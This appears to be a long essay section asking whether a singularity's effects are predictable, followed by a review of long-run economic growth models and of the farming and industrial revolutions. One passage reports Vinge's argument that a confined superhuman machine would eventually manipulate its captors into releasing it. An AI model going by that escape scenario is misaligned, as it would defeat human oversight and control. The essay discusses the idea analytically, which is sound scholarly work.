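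## Are the effects really unpredictable?

Some effects of a singularity would be very hard to predict, but nobody has shown that all of them would be. Vinge made the best-known case for unpredictability, and it depends on superhuman minds. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People will create minds far more intelligent than their own.
2. Those minds will shape most of what happens afterwards.
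3. People can't model such minds well enough to foresee what they will do.
4. So people can't foresee what will happen afterwards.

Vinge reached this view partly as a novelist. Science-fiction writers try to work out in detail what technology might do, and Vinge wrote in 1993 that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their strangest ideas millions of years ahead, but now even an empire among the nearby planets seemed to belong to a time after humans. To support the second premise, he argued that a superhuman machine would not be our tool, just as we are not the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

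The third premise needs more than fast thinking. If a machine thought like a human engineer but a thousand times faster, we could roughly guess its output from what many engineers would produce in many years. Vinge called this kind of speedup "weak superhumanity". He thought we should base our guesses about the world after a singularity on strong superhumanity, meaning a mind of a better kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

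His boldest wording comes from a 1995 interview with *Wired* magazine, kept in an Elon University database of predictions. He said he called the event a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

### Mark Twain and the goldfish

More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reprints a comparison Vinge liked to use. He thought that if Mark Twain were brought to 1997 in a time machine, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and he would love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". In Vinge's view, people could understand the changes earlier technology brought, as Twain could, but would understand the world after a singularity no better than the goldfish would understand 1997.

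The comparison is about explaining a world that already exists, which is different from predicting it. Twain might have understood a computer in an afternoon, but he could not have predicted one in 1890. The goldfish will never understand its owner, but it can learn that food arrives when she walks up to the tank. In the same way, people can foresee something that nobody could explain to them.

Finney (1998) made a similar point about ants, which successfully predict some aspects of human behaviour. He wrote that even if we are like ants to the minds that come after a singularity, we might still be able to draw some simple conclusions about what they will do. If Vinge's goldfish comparison is right, we might live among events whose causes we could never understand. But Vinge concludes that we can't foresee those events, and he needs a further reason for that.

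Four such reasons come up in the debate: we can't predict future knowledge, errors in forecasts grow, we can't predict the moves of a smarter agent, and forecasts go out of date too quickly. Each supports Vinge only if it applies to a singularity in a way that it doesn't apply to ordinary change.

### Nobody can know tomorrow's discoveries today

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the most general argument for unpredictability in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, but nobody can predict by scientific methods what scientists will discover, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

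Popper was arguing against thinkers who believed they had found laws of history. His argument doesn't involve superhuman minds, and it applied just as well in 1750. If the kind of unpredictability he described were enough for a singularity, people would have been living in one since they began doing science.

Popper's argument rules out knowing what a discovery will be, but it leaves a lot of room for other forecasts, such as how fast some measurable quantity will grow. An engineer in 1975 could not have described the methods that chip makers would use in 2005, but by extending Moore's law she could have predicted roughly how many transistors they would fit on a chip. Popper himself allowed for predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, as in economics.

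Popper's argument becomes more important as new discoveries account for more of what happens, but this is a difference of degree. A village in 1300 could plan its next ten harvests without worrying much about what scholars might find out. If most of what people ate, earned and died of depended on discoveries less than a year old, the argument would apply to almost everything they wanted to know about the future.

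Popper also applied his argument to calculating machines. He thought that no predictor of any kind can predict its own future results before it reaches them. A superintelligence would therefore have a prediction horizon too. It might predict further ahead than people can, but it could not predict its own future discoveries.

### Small errors that grow

Some systems are unpredictable even when everyone knows their rules. Hamacher's model of a market is one, but a much simpler rule can show the same property. Suppose a share index lies between 0 and 1, and next month's value is 4x(1 − x), where x is this month's value. If the index starts at 0.300, it stands at 0.04 after ten months, but if it starts at 0.301, it stands at 0.62.

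Under this rule, an error in the first measurement doubles each month on average, so after ten months it is about 1,024 times as large. An investor who measures the index a thousand times more accurately can therefore predict it only about ten months further ahead, and another ten months would require another thousandfold improvement.

Weather is similarly sensitive to small errors, so this sensitivity doesn't set a singularity apart. It also doesn't prevent us from predicting averages. From almost any starting value, the index spends half its time above 0.5 in the long run, just as people can expect July to be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any particular day.

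The problem gets much worse if the steps speed up. Suppose the first step takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the step before it. The first ten steps then take almost two years. Measuring a thousand times better would extend the forecast by only ten more steps, which take about 17 hours. An explosion could therefore make better measurement nearly useless, but only if errors grew at the pace of the technology. They might in a forecast of trading between machines, but not in a weather forecast, because faster computers won't make the atmosphere move faster.

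### The moves of a smarter agent

Yudkowsky's chess example, in which predicting a player's every move requires playing as well as she does, comes closest to Vinge's own reasoning. But a spectator who can't predict her moves can often predict the result. Under the Elo system, which rates chess players by their results, a player rated 800 above her opponent should score about 99 per cent of the points in their games. A larger gap makes the result more certain without making her moves easier to guess.

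Vinge himself made a prediction of this sort in 1993, when he argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with limited contact with their captors, who think a million times more slowly. One day for the captors would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to think. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer some "helpful advice" that led to freedom, though he didn't know what the advice would be.

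*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), argues that people may fail to recognise a smarter agent's solution even when told about it. A doctor in 1300, for example, would have had no reason to think that scratching matter from a cowpox sore into a child's arm could prevent smallpox. He could have understood the instructions, and he would have recognised the result, since fewer children would have died, but he would never have listed the method as a possible treatment. For the same reason, a list of everything a superintelligence might try would probably leave out what it actually did.

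A singularity driven by superintelligence could differ from ordinary change because there might be no experts who could warn the rest of us. Most people can't follow a surgeon's decisions, but other surgeons can, and they can warn everyone else. If no human could follow a superhuman mind's decisions, no human could give that warning. A singularity made of many interacting technologies, with people still making the decisions, would not have this problem.

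The chess prediction also depends on knowing what the player wants. A spectator who didn't know whether she was trying to win could not predict even the result.

### Forecasts that go out of date

Fast change can make a forecast useless before anyone has time to revise it. Suppose that major surprises happen at random, once every five years on average, and that a government reviews its plans every January. A plan then has an 82 per cent chance of lasting the year without a major surprise. If surprises come ten times as often and the reviews stay annual, the chance falls to 14 per cent.

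Speed alone does not make change unpredictable. If computing power doubled every month without fail, a forecaster could predict next year's level as easily as next month's. Predictability depends on how many surprises occur between one revision of the forecast and the next.

In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge gave the extreme example of Slammer, a program that spread itself between computers. He recalled that it had reached nearly every vulnerable machine in the world within about 20 minutes, which is too little time for a committee to meet. He thought superhuman intelligence on a network might develop about as abruptly, over an afternoon or a hundred hours, though most of his friends considered this terribly unlikely.

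Reviewing plans more often helps. In the example above, a government that reviewed its plans every five weeks would be back at 82 per cent. In an explosion, change would eventually become too fast for any fixed review schedule, but a forecaster whose own methods sped up along with events could keep pace.

### Would the new minds run everything?

Vinge's second premise, that the new minds would shape most of what happens, received less attention in the 1998 exchange than his third, but Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computers, questioned it. He called an AI dominant if it took control of every area in which people care about being in charge, and he thought it far from certain that a superintelligent AI would do so. He argued that very intelligent beings may lack the wish or the ability to rule, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president.

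In Nielsen's more extreme example, humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly need different things. If superintelligent machines wanted something that people hardly use, parts of human life might go on much as before and stay as predictable as they are now. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, similarly expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity and barely notice it.

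Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria. He suggested that superhuman minds might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster, but added that some second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck where we live. This is a serious problem for Nielsen's argument, because a single mind that wanted the same land or energy as people would be enough to disrupt human plans. Nielsen's argument does show that the second premise needs its own defence, since we can't infer from a mind's intelligence how much of the world it will change.

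### A wall or a fog?

Hanson disputed the third premise. The goldfish comparison places all creatures on one scale of intelligence and assumes that those lower down can't understand those much higher up. Hanson thought the important difference was that people, unlike goldfish, have general language and abstract thought. A goldfish doesn't understand us because it seems unable to understand anything abstract. People can think abstractly about minds, and have sciences for doing so.

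In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message to the Extropians mailing list for enthusiasts about future technology, Hanson (1998) described how he would use those sciences. He would imagine a "zoo of possible minds", ask when each kind would become possible and useful to build, and then ask which kinds would do best in competition. He saw little reason to believe that this work would miss the concepts that matter, which is what the belief in incomprehensible minds implies. He pointed to quantum computers, which researchers had learned a great deal about after only a few years of serious thought.

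He accepted that nobody could work out every way so many kinds of mind might interact. Our view of the future would therefore fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp wall.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also reject the single scale. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and worse than humans in others, in patterns unlike those of people. This supports Hanson against the goldfish comparison, but such a mix of abilities would also make forecasting harder. We can safely assume that a person who can prove difficult theorems can also count the chairs in a room, but we could not assume this of a strange enough mind.

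Damien Sullivan, another participant in 1998, went further than Hanson and argued that a person with enough time and memory can carry out any computation a computer can. He concluded that all healthy humans and other thinking beings should be able to understand the same things. He was willing to believe in minds much faster and larger than ours, but he considered belief in thoughts forever beyond us "nothing more than religious faith".

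Nielsen objected that two computers can solve the same problems but need very different resources to do it. In principle, a person with a pencil can do everything that a computer chip does. But if the chip performs ten billion steps in a second and the person takes ten seconds over each step, she will need about 3,000 years to reproduce that one second of work. Even a correct answer would then come too late to be useful as a forecast.

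Nielsen's objection weakens Hanson's argument too. People might understand what kind of mind a superintelligence was and still be unable to work out its next decision in time. Nielsen suggested asking whether its behaviour would be incomprehensible all of the time, some of the time or never. He thought the laws of nature allowed some thought processes that people could not follow in detail even in principle, but he didn't claim that these would be the most important ones. "Some of the time" is the most plausible answer, which suggests that prediction would be harder but not impossible.

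### What people could know in advance

Nielsen also argued that predicting something requires only good reason to treat some outcomes as more likely than others, not certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, people had good grounds for giving Bill Clinton a very high probability of beating Bob Dole, though nobody knew for certain that he would. By this standard, "completely unknowable" would mean that we had no reason to consider any future more likely than any other, a claim Nielsen found ridiculous.

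Physics and mathematics already exclude some futures. Nielsen gave these examples:

- Under special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, so faster-than-light communication is very probably impossible.
- No device can make perfect copies of unknown quantum states. Two groups of researchers proved this in 1982, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s.
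- Computer scientists have proved that neither an ordinary computer nor a quantum computer can solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value efficiently. Even moderately large cases would take far too much time and memory.

The second example shows that people can discover new limits without discovering any new physics. Nielsen therefore opposed what he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, which holds that prediction is pointless because new technology will make everything possible that physics allows. Even if technology could do all that, he argued, people would still have a tremendous amount to learn about what physics allows.

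He conceded that such limits were "arguably not so interesting", and that he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about future politics or economics. This concession is important because a forecast can be informative about one question and tell us nothing about another. Suppose that eight outcomes seem equally likely, and physics rules out four of them. A forecaster's chance of guessing the outcome doubles, from one in eight to one in four. But if people survive in two of the remaining four and die out in the other two, her chance of guessing whether they survive is only one in two.

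Bostrom had more ambitious predictions in mind. He wrote that unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that we don't know what a singularity would bring and can't find out. If we were convinced of that, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since we couldn't foresee how any of our actions would affect the world after it.

This doesn't prove the claim false, since preparation might really be pointless. But it exposes a tension in Vinge's essay. He wrote that people had the freedom to "establish initial conditions" and to make things happen in less harmful ways. He compared this to starting an avalanche, and admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. His advice makes sense only if some nudges are more likely than others to help, in which case the future is not completely unknowable.

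Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He disagreed with Vinge's suggestion that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations become too strange for us to interact with. He also thought economics would help predict some of the behaviour of many independent agents if they were competing.

Bostrom's main argument was that to predict the outcome, we would mostly need to know the values of whoever built the first superintelligence. People will build it, or become it, so they should be able to influence what it values, and its technology will then let it shape the world to fit those values. He saw no reason to expect a sufficiently intelligent being to rebel and choose a nobler purpose. It might want only to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found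 it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a thing. He pictured the future as having a fairly small number of tracks, one for each set of values that influential people were likely to hold. Once events got onto a track, they would follow it to the end.

The chess spectator needs to know what the stronger player wants, and Bostrom's argument gives a reason to think that we could. Its main condition, which he stated himself, is that the builders make no serious mistake. If they accidentally gave the machine values other than the ones they intended, knowing the builders' values would not help. He also suspected that there would be only one dominant agent. If there were several with different values, the outcome would depend on how they bargained or fought.

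Even with a single agent and no mistakes, we might know the goal without knowing what achieving it would look like. Bostrom asked what a universe containing as much pleasure as possible would look like, and accepted that this might be hard to calculate. We might also be unable to imagine how it would feel to live there. He granted that, in that sense, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, although we could still usefully predict much of their behaviour.

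Bostrom replaces the question of what an unimaginable mind will do with questions about who will build it, what they will want and how carefully they will work. This shifts most of the uncertainty to people in the years before a singularity rather than removing it. These questions are also hard, but people can investigate them and act on the answers.

### The horizon depends on the observer

Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 participants, thought "unpredictable" meant little until somebody said who was predicting what. In every prediction, an observer chooses some quantities and estimates their values for a certain time ahead. He believed nobody had a good model of how modern civilisation was developing, so most people had already reached the point of unpredictability, and the future would stay about as confusing for them. He preferred the name "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because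 a horizon is in a different place for each observer and moves with them.

Chislenko also doubted that forecasters were tracking the right quantities. People had plotted population until its growth slowed, then energy use until that slowed, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. Each time, they saw all of history as preparation for whichever quantity was then rising fastest. He remembered calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

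Chislenko expected progress to outpace people who had not enhanced their minds, but he thought that large research organisations might predict the system better than anyone had before. So two observers living at the same time could differ greatly in how far ahead they could predict.

Vinge had heard this idea at an AI conference in 1982, where he used the word "singularity" during a panel. According to Orban, Moravec told Vinge that he agreed with everything except the word. Moravec thought that someone who took part in the transition would find it smooth and intelligible. "I intend to ride that curve," he said, and he expected to see clearly what was going on. By 2008 Vinge accepted that his claims about unintelligibility might be a "moot point" if people became smarter along the way.

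Moravec's reply is stronger on understanding than on prediction. A participant might understand each change and still not know what was coming next, since by Popper's argument nobody, however intelligent, can foresee their own discoveries. The reply also applies only to those who take part in the changes. Sullivan, who likewise thought that the singularity was largely a matter of perspective, compared those who do not take part to a chimpanzee watching early humans drive its species towards extinction.

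If the observer decides, though, the claim may become too easy to satisfy. SF Encyclopedia mentions the suggestion that some version of the singularity has already happened, because earlier versions of our culture could not have predicted a life linked by the internet and mobile phones. By that reasoning, people in 1900 were living after a singularity from the point of view of people in 1700.

### Does the idea work like a religious belief?

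Sandberg objected on practical grounds, in remarks that Broderick quoted in the 1998 exchange. He said that the most dangerous version of the singularity idea was a change into something more than human, because it was so overwhelming. Many discussions of it, he said, ended when somebody claimed that nobody could predict anything about the world afterwards, much as a believer might call something the will of God. He also said that people who saw the event as all-powerful and inevitable came to feel helpless.

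Hanson used the same comparison to argue against the word "unknowable". He wrote that the word had become a mental block, and that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for trying to analyse what would come after the singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans instead. He also doubted that Vinge really believed the future was unknowable, since Vinge admitted that he liked to think about it. In 1993 Vinge had written that he expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem they were working on.

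Others saw a religious pattern in the hopes for a singularity. Max More thought the idea combined technological excitement with Christian expectations of the end of the world. The novelist David Brin placed it alongside Marxism, Freud's theories and the promise of nuclear energy too cheap to meter, in a long tradition of seeking a higher existence through knowledge and skill. Brin still thought a singularity very likely, partly because the alternative was "too awful to accept". In his view, weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that people needed to grow wiser quickly to survive. That danger is a good reason to want such growth, but it isn't evidence that it will happen.

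Yudkowsky's contribution that year fits the charge best. He called the final stage the "Techno-Rapture", wrote that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity, and said that it was both good and certain to happen unless humanity died out first. Vinge replied that he felt great sympathy for what Yudkowsky had written and that this was a reason to be careful. He said that many successful ideologies had told people that something was both good and inevitable, and that this worked whether or not the claim was true, though sometimes it is. Yudkowsky later abandoned his position.

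Vinge's caution is reasonable. A religious hope can turn out to be right, so the resemblance to religion can't settle whether a singularity will happen. The resemblance matters more for the claim that the effects are totally unpredictable, because nobody could give evidence about a future of which nothing can be known. Anyone who accepts that claim can't promise immortality or warn of extinction, whereas most prophecies tell people what to expect.

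The criticism that the idea stops people thinking applies more to some of Vinge's readers than to Vinge. He told Hanson that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that if the transition was slow, doing so was "a matter of life and death". In his novels, he worked around the unpredictability by inventing a galaxy divided into zones, with superhuman minds in some and people much like us in others.

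### Vinge's own answer

In Vinge's experience, people usually doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, but he found it interesting that the most frequent criticism in 1998 concerned his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He wrote that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

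He gave an example of a superhuman mind that people might partly understand. It would consist of an enormous number of simpler parts, coordinating vast amounts of information outside its awareness. The part that made the decisions might not be much deeper than a human being, and would be like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. We could perhaps talk to such a mind and understand its reasons, though we could not reproduce the work behind its hunches.

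In the discussion that followed the comments, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, defended only the milder claim that progress would be harder to understand than in the past. He said this did not restrict what the world afterwards might be like, and he welcomed speculation about it, though he usually acknowledged first that he had no business speculating. He thought the most likely scenario was a very sudden takeoff in a network of many small devices, and the second most likely was no singularity at all, because people failed to manage complex software. This ranking is a prediction by Nielsen's standard, though it concerns how a singularity might arrive more than what would follow.

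This was the answer over which Hanson lost patience, and he called his attempt at a focused discussion a mistake.

Vinge did not permanently replace the stronger claim with the milder one. In his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described what lies beyond a singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". But he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world afterwards was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". Nearly twenty years after his NASA essay, in Education Futures' *The singularity and schools*, he still defended the word "singularity" because it suggested "vast and unknowable change".

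These statements differ in strength, and only some of them specify who would be unable to know the future. The statement to Blaschke does, and it is easier to defend than the one in *Wired* because it leaves open what people could know once they had gone through the singularity. It still goes too far in calling the world after the singularity unknowable to everyone who hasn't gone through it, since people can already rule out faster-than-light messages in that world.

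### How far ahead, and for whom

These objections rule out total unpredictability. We know some physical limits, we can sometimes predict a result without predicting the moves that lead to it, and Vinge's second premise is a prediction about who will be in charge.

The effects of a singularity would still be partly unpredictable, but that doesn't distinguish it from other periods of change. Nobody can foresee what will be discovered, and nobody could in 1750 either. If a singularity only had to be unpredictable in this sense, the third condition of the working definition would exclude almost nothing.

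The most useful version combines Chislenko's observer with a length of time. Everyone has a prediction horizon, but some horizons are further away than others. A farmer in 1300 knew nothing about the year 2000, but he could describe life in 1330 fairly well, and thirty years was long enough to raise children and plant an orchard. The horizon would matter in a new way if it became shorter than the time people need to prepare. Suppose a city takes ten years to build a flood barrier. Its planners can build the right one if they can foresee the city's needs thirty years ahead, but if they can see only two years ahead, the city may no longer need a barrier by the time they finish it.

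This version also answers the suggestion that a singularity has already happened. People in 1700 could not have predicted 1900, but society had two centuries to adjust, and at most points during that time people could plan for their own children. An explosion might bring changes of that size within a few years. Superhuman minds would further reduce how far ahead people could predict, because no human expert could explain in advance what those minds were likely to do.

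People can also test this version, unlike the claim that everything is unknowable. They can record forecasts for one, five and ten years ahead, and later check whether each set was more accurate than guessing. If the ten-year forecasts became no better than guesses, then the five-year ones, and then the one-year ones, the horizon would be getting closer. The result would hold only for those forecasters and questions, so a group with better tools might find that its horizon had hardly moved.

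## Were the farming and industrial revolutions singularities?

Farming and industry both changed how most people lived, so they are good tests of the definition. Hanson considers both singularities. The economic historian Brad DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, put the singularity in the long nineteenth century and thought we might never again see such profound change so quickly. Both claims depend partly on how fast the economy grew in times when hardly anyone kept records.

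### Hanson's three growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, studied two million years of world output. He started with estimates that DeLong had derived from population figures, using a simple rule linking a poor population's growth rate to its output per person. For years before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced a single author's forty-year-old speculations with newer estimates based partly on genetic evidence. By these estimates, there were about 10,000 humans two million years ago and 500,000 around 750,000 BC. His series had 54 data points.

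He described the series as a sequence of growth modes, each of them exponential. To join an old mode to a new one, he used the formula

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x is the part of output that grows at the old rate and y is the part that grows at the new one. If a is 1, the two simply add up. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to 0 makes it very slow.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of output | Speed compared with the mode before |
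|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

The mode before hunting is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson admits that this isn't directly comparable with economic output. The last row gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, though the world economy has never grown that fast. This is because the switch to industry in his fit is so gradual (a is 0.094, compared with 2.4 for farming) that it doesn't reach its midpoint until 2020.

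By Hanson's measure, the average error of this fit was 1.7 per cent. The best-fitting hyperbola had an error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004.

If the next jump is about as large as the earlier ones, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) to 2.3, 2.2 or 1.3 weeks, depending on whether it is divided by 144, 152 or 246. An economy that doubled every two weeks would double 26 times in a year, multiplying its output by about 67 million. Hanson called such results fantastic, but added that an accurate forecast of the earlier jumps would have seemed fantastic too.

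The precision is misleading, because three ratios are a very small sample and one of them comes from animal brains. Hanson fitted the data almost as well with a sum of four exponentials. In that fit, industry arrives in two stages, with a doubling time of 58 years from 1730 and 15 years from 1903. The same method then gives a next doubling time of three weeks to four years. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster growth mode within a century.

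The date is even less certain. If output had to grow as much under industry as it did under hunting or farming, the next switch was due in 1976 or 1996. When Hanson counted only the doublings of the industrial part, he got 2067 or 2075. He also tested the three-mode fit using only the data up to 1900. It gave nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the midpoint of the switch at 2060. It also predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold.

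### Why Hanson counts the earlier switches

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson counted both revolutions as singularities because each switch took much less time than the economy had needed to double under the old mode. The switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries. He thought that very few innovations change the growth rate of their era, and that even fire, writing and computers did not. The next switch would therefore be at least the third singularity, and perhaps the fifth, depending on how one counts.

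Farming passes his test easily, because three thousand years is just over 1 per cent of 224,000 years. Industry passes less clearly, because three centuries is a third of 909 years, and in his model the switch was only half complete by 2020.

The passage that Econlib (2008) quotes from the article also contains a mistake, or at least a confusing step. Hanson says that an economy now doubling every 15 years would speed up 60- to 250-fold and then double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives doubling times of about three weeks to three months. His shorter times require a starting doubling time close to the model's 6.3 years.

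### One curve or several steps

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted the same history with a single accelerating curve. He described the work for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The technical version is Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Leaving out some details, his equation is

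growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where y is world output, s is a constant, and δ allows for steady gains or losses from outside the loop. The exponent B measures how much a bigger economy speeds up growth. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is above 0, it is hyperbolic. Using output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. The shocks stand for events such as epidemics. They feed into later growth, so one bad century can delay everything that follows.

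In this model, output becomes infinite, most likely around 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. That probability depends on the equation being right, and the equation, as Roodman says, conflicts with the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, so output might rise enormously, perhaps because of AI, or it might collapse.

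On Roodman's graph, which has logarithmic scales on both axes, the farming and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle undulations" around a straight line. If he is right, they were not separate jumps.

Roodman's own test gives some support to Hanson, however. When Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10 per cent chance of output reaching its actual 1820 level. He concluded that growth may well speed up in episodes, and that there is a significant chance those episodes are over.

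Roodman pointed out that a series of ever faster modes also leads to a singularity. If a mode with two-week doublings gave way to one 150 times faster, output would double every 2.2 hours, and in the next mode it would double in under a minute. If each mode lasted nine doublings, the whole infinite series would take little more than four months. Hanson had called it "quite unreasonable" to expect such a series.

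Recent growth has been slower than either model would suggest. Hanson's formula puts growth in 2020 halfway between the rates of the old and new modes, at about 5.5 per cent a year, which would double output every 12 or 13 years. By Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double after 2000. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, an analysis by a colleague, reports that the model gives a 50 per cent chance of growth reaching 30 per cent a year by 2043.

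Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, proposes that the loop between population and technology drove the long acceleration, then weakened once richer people began to have fewer children. This would explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate over the past 150 years.

### How good are the ancient figures?

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examined the claim, associated with Kremer, that the economy's growth rate had risen in proportion to its size ever since farming began. Garfinkel doubted that the ancient data could support this hyperbolic pattern. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Weak evidence is a common problem in estimates of ancient populations. What We Owe the Future's *How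 have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) lists educated guesses as one of only three ways to make them, alongside genetic and archaeological evidence.

Garfinkel accepted that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution. But he found almost no sign that this continued an older trend, and thought a single change in the growth rate fitted the evidence at least as well.

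Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defended the continuous curve, showed that the evidence for acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. If the population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000-fold. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and the population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase over the earlier 10,000 years, which is believable without any acceleration.

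In the discussion below Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any value above 0 leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above 0 was the more important question. His estimate from population data up to 1700 ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with exponential growth, slowing growth, or a hyperbola only a little weaker than Roodman's.

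Christiano agreed that the data were poor, but thought this removed just one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. He preferred the single curve because three exponentials have more numbers to adjust, which alone should make them fit better. He also thought they fitted the more reliable data since 1500 very badly. Garfinkel replied that a change from one kind of economy to another need not look like a sum of exponentials. Potatoes and maize from the Americas had also raised the population after 1500, which he saw as something of a fluke.

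Neither persuaded the other, though Garfinkel ended by calling the two accounts "at least comparably plausible". Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, written after the exchange, calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration. This seems fair, because we can't tell from the record whether farming was a jump or part of a smooth curve, but we can tell that growth was much faster around 1900 than around 1500.

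### The same milestones on two curves

Lists of milestones, which some people use because output figures are missing, are just as sensitive to a few choices. Roodman mentions François Meyer, who in 1947 based a law of acceleration in human history on four dates: 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. Each gap is about 0.4 times as long as the one before. If that pattern continued, infinitely many milestones would arrive by about 2180. Leaving out AD 1100 would move the end of the series to nearly AD 5000.

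Modis fitted an S-curve to the same turning points that Kurzweil saw as continuing acceleration. Both curves can fit because an S-curve is close to an exponential early on. For example, an S-curve that starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 1,000 is at 9.9 when an exponential with almost the same initial growth rate reaches 10, and at 91 when the exponential reaches 100. The gap is obvious only when the exponential reaches 1,000 and the S-curve is at 500.

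Milestones from the distant past therefore can't settle the dispute. The most recent ones might, but people disagree most about which recent inventions will matter. Sandberg gives one reason Modis might be right. If the universe contains only a limited number of useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find. The "singularity" would then be the fairly brief period in which a species goes from knowing almost nothing useful to knowing almost everything useful. On this reading, as on Kurzweil's, farming and industry were steps toward the singularity.

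### Farming against the three conditions

Farming meets the interaction condition. Garfinkel lists land clearance, the spread and breeding of crops and animals, the build-up of draft animals, and small improvements that farmers found through practice. These changes reinforced one another. An ox could pull a plough, which let a family work more land, and the extra land could feed another ox. People who moved from camp to camp could not build up wealth in this way. Larger harvests also supported more people, who could make more improvements.

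Farming may not meet the explosion condition. Suppose hunters' output stays at 1,000 units, while farmers' output starts at 1 unit and doubles every 900 years. In the first 900 years, total output grows by 0.1 per cent. After 9,000 years the farmers produce 1,024 units, and in the next 900 years total output grows by about 50 per cent. The whole economy's growth rate has risen about 500-fold, although farming's growth rate stayed the same. Once nearly everyone farms, the economy's doubling time stops shortening.

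Hanson's own interpretation is similar. Farming populations had grown exponentially for thousands of years before the switch to farming was visible in the total. The switch was sharp because farming competed with hunting for the same land and labour. In his fitted model, the doubling time then stayed near 900 years for most of recorded history.

Radiocarbon dates, which archaeologists use to estimate past populations, show bursts of growth in several regions at different times. According to Garfinkel, researchers usually attribute each burst to the start of intensive farming. Christiano suspected that they had dated the start of farming to whenever growth picked up, in which case the timing would not be evidence that farming caused the growth. Garfinkel didn't know whether they had done this.

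DeLong (2026) writes in *WEEK 2*, notes for an economic history course, that from 5000 BC to AD 1500 better technology led to more people but not to better lives, and that farmers became shorter, sicker and more unequal than foragers. Nobody knows what foragers expected, but they might well have guessed wrong about these effects, since better ways of getting food would seem likely to make people better off. Still, a few millennia is more than a hundred generations. Most parents could have foreseen their children's way of life quite well, so the prediction horizon probably stayed further ahead than anyone needed to see.

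### Industry against the three conditions

The interaction is easier to trace in the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel summarises an account by the economic historian Robert Allen, in which growing trade created a boom in English textiles. The boom raised wages and gave employers a reason to look for labour-saving machines, and England had cheap coal to run them. Jobs in trade and manufacturing also encouraged more people to learn to read and calculate, which helped supply inventors. Together these changes made it worthwhile to develop engines and, later, organised research. Invention could then sustain growth that trade alone could not.

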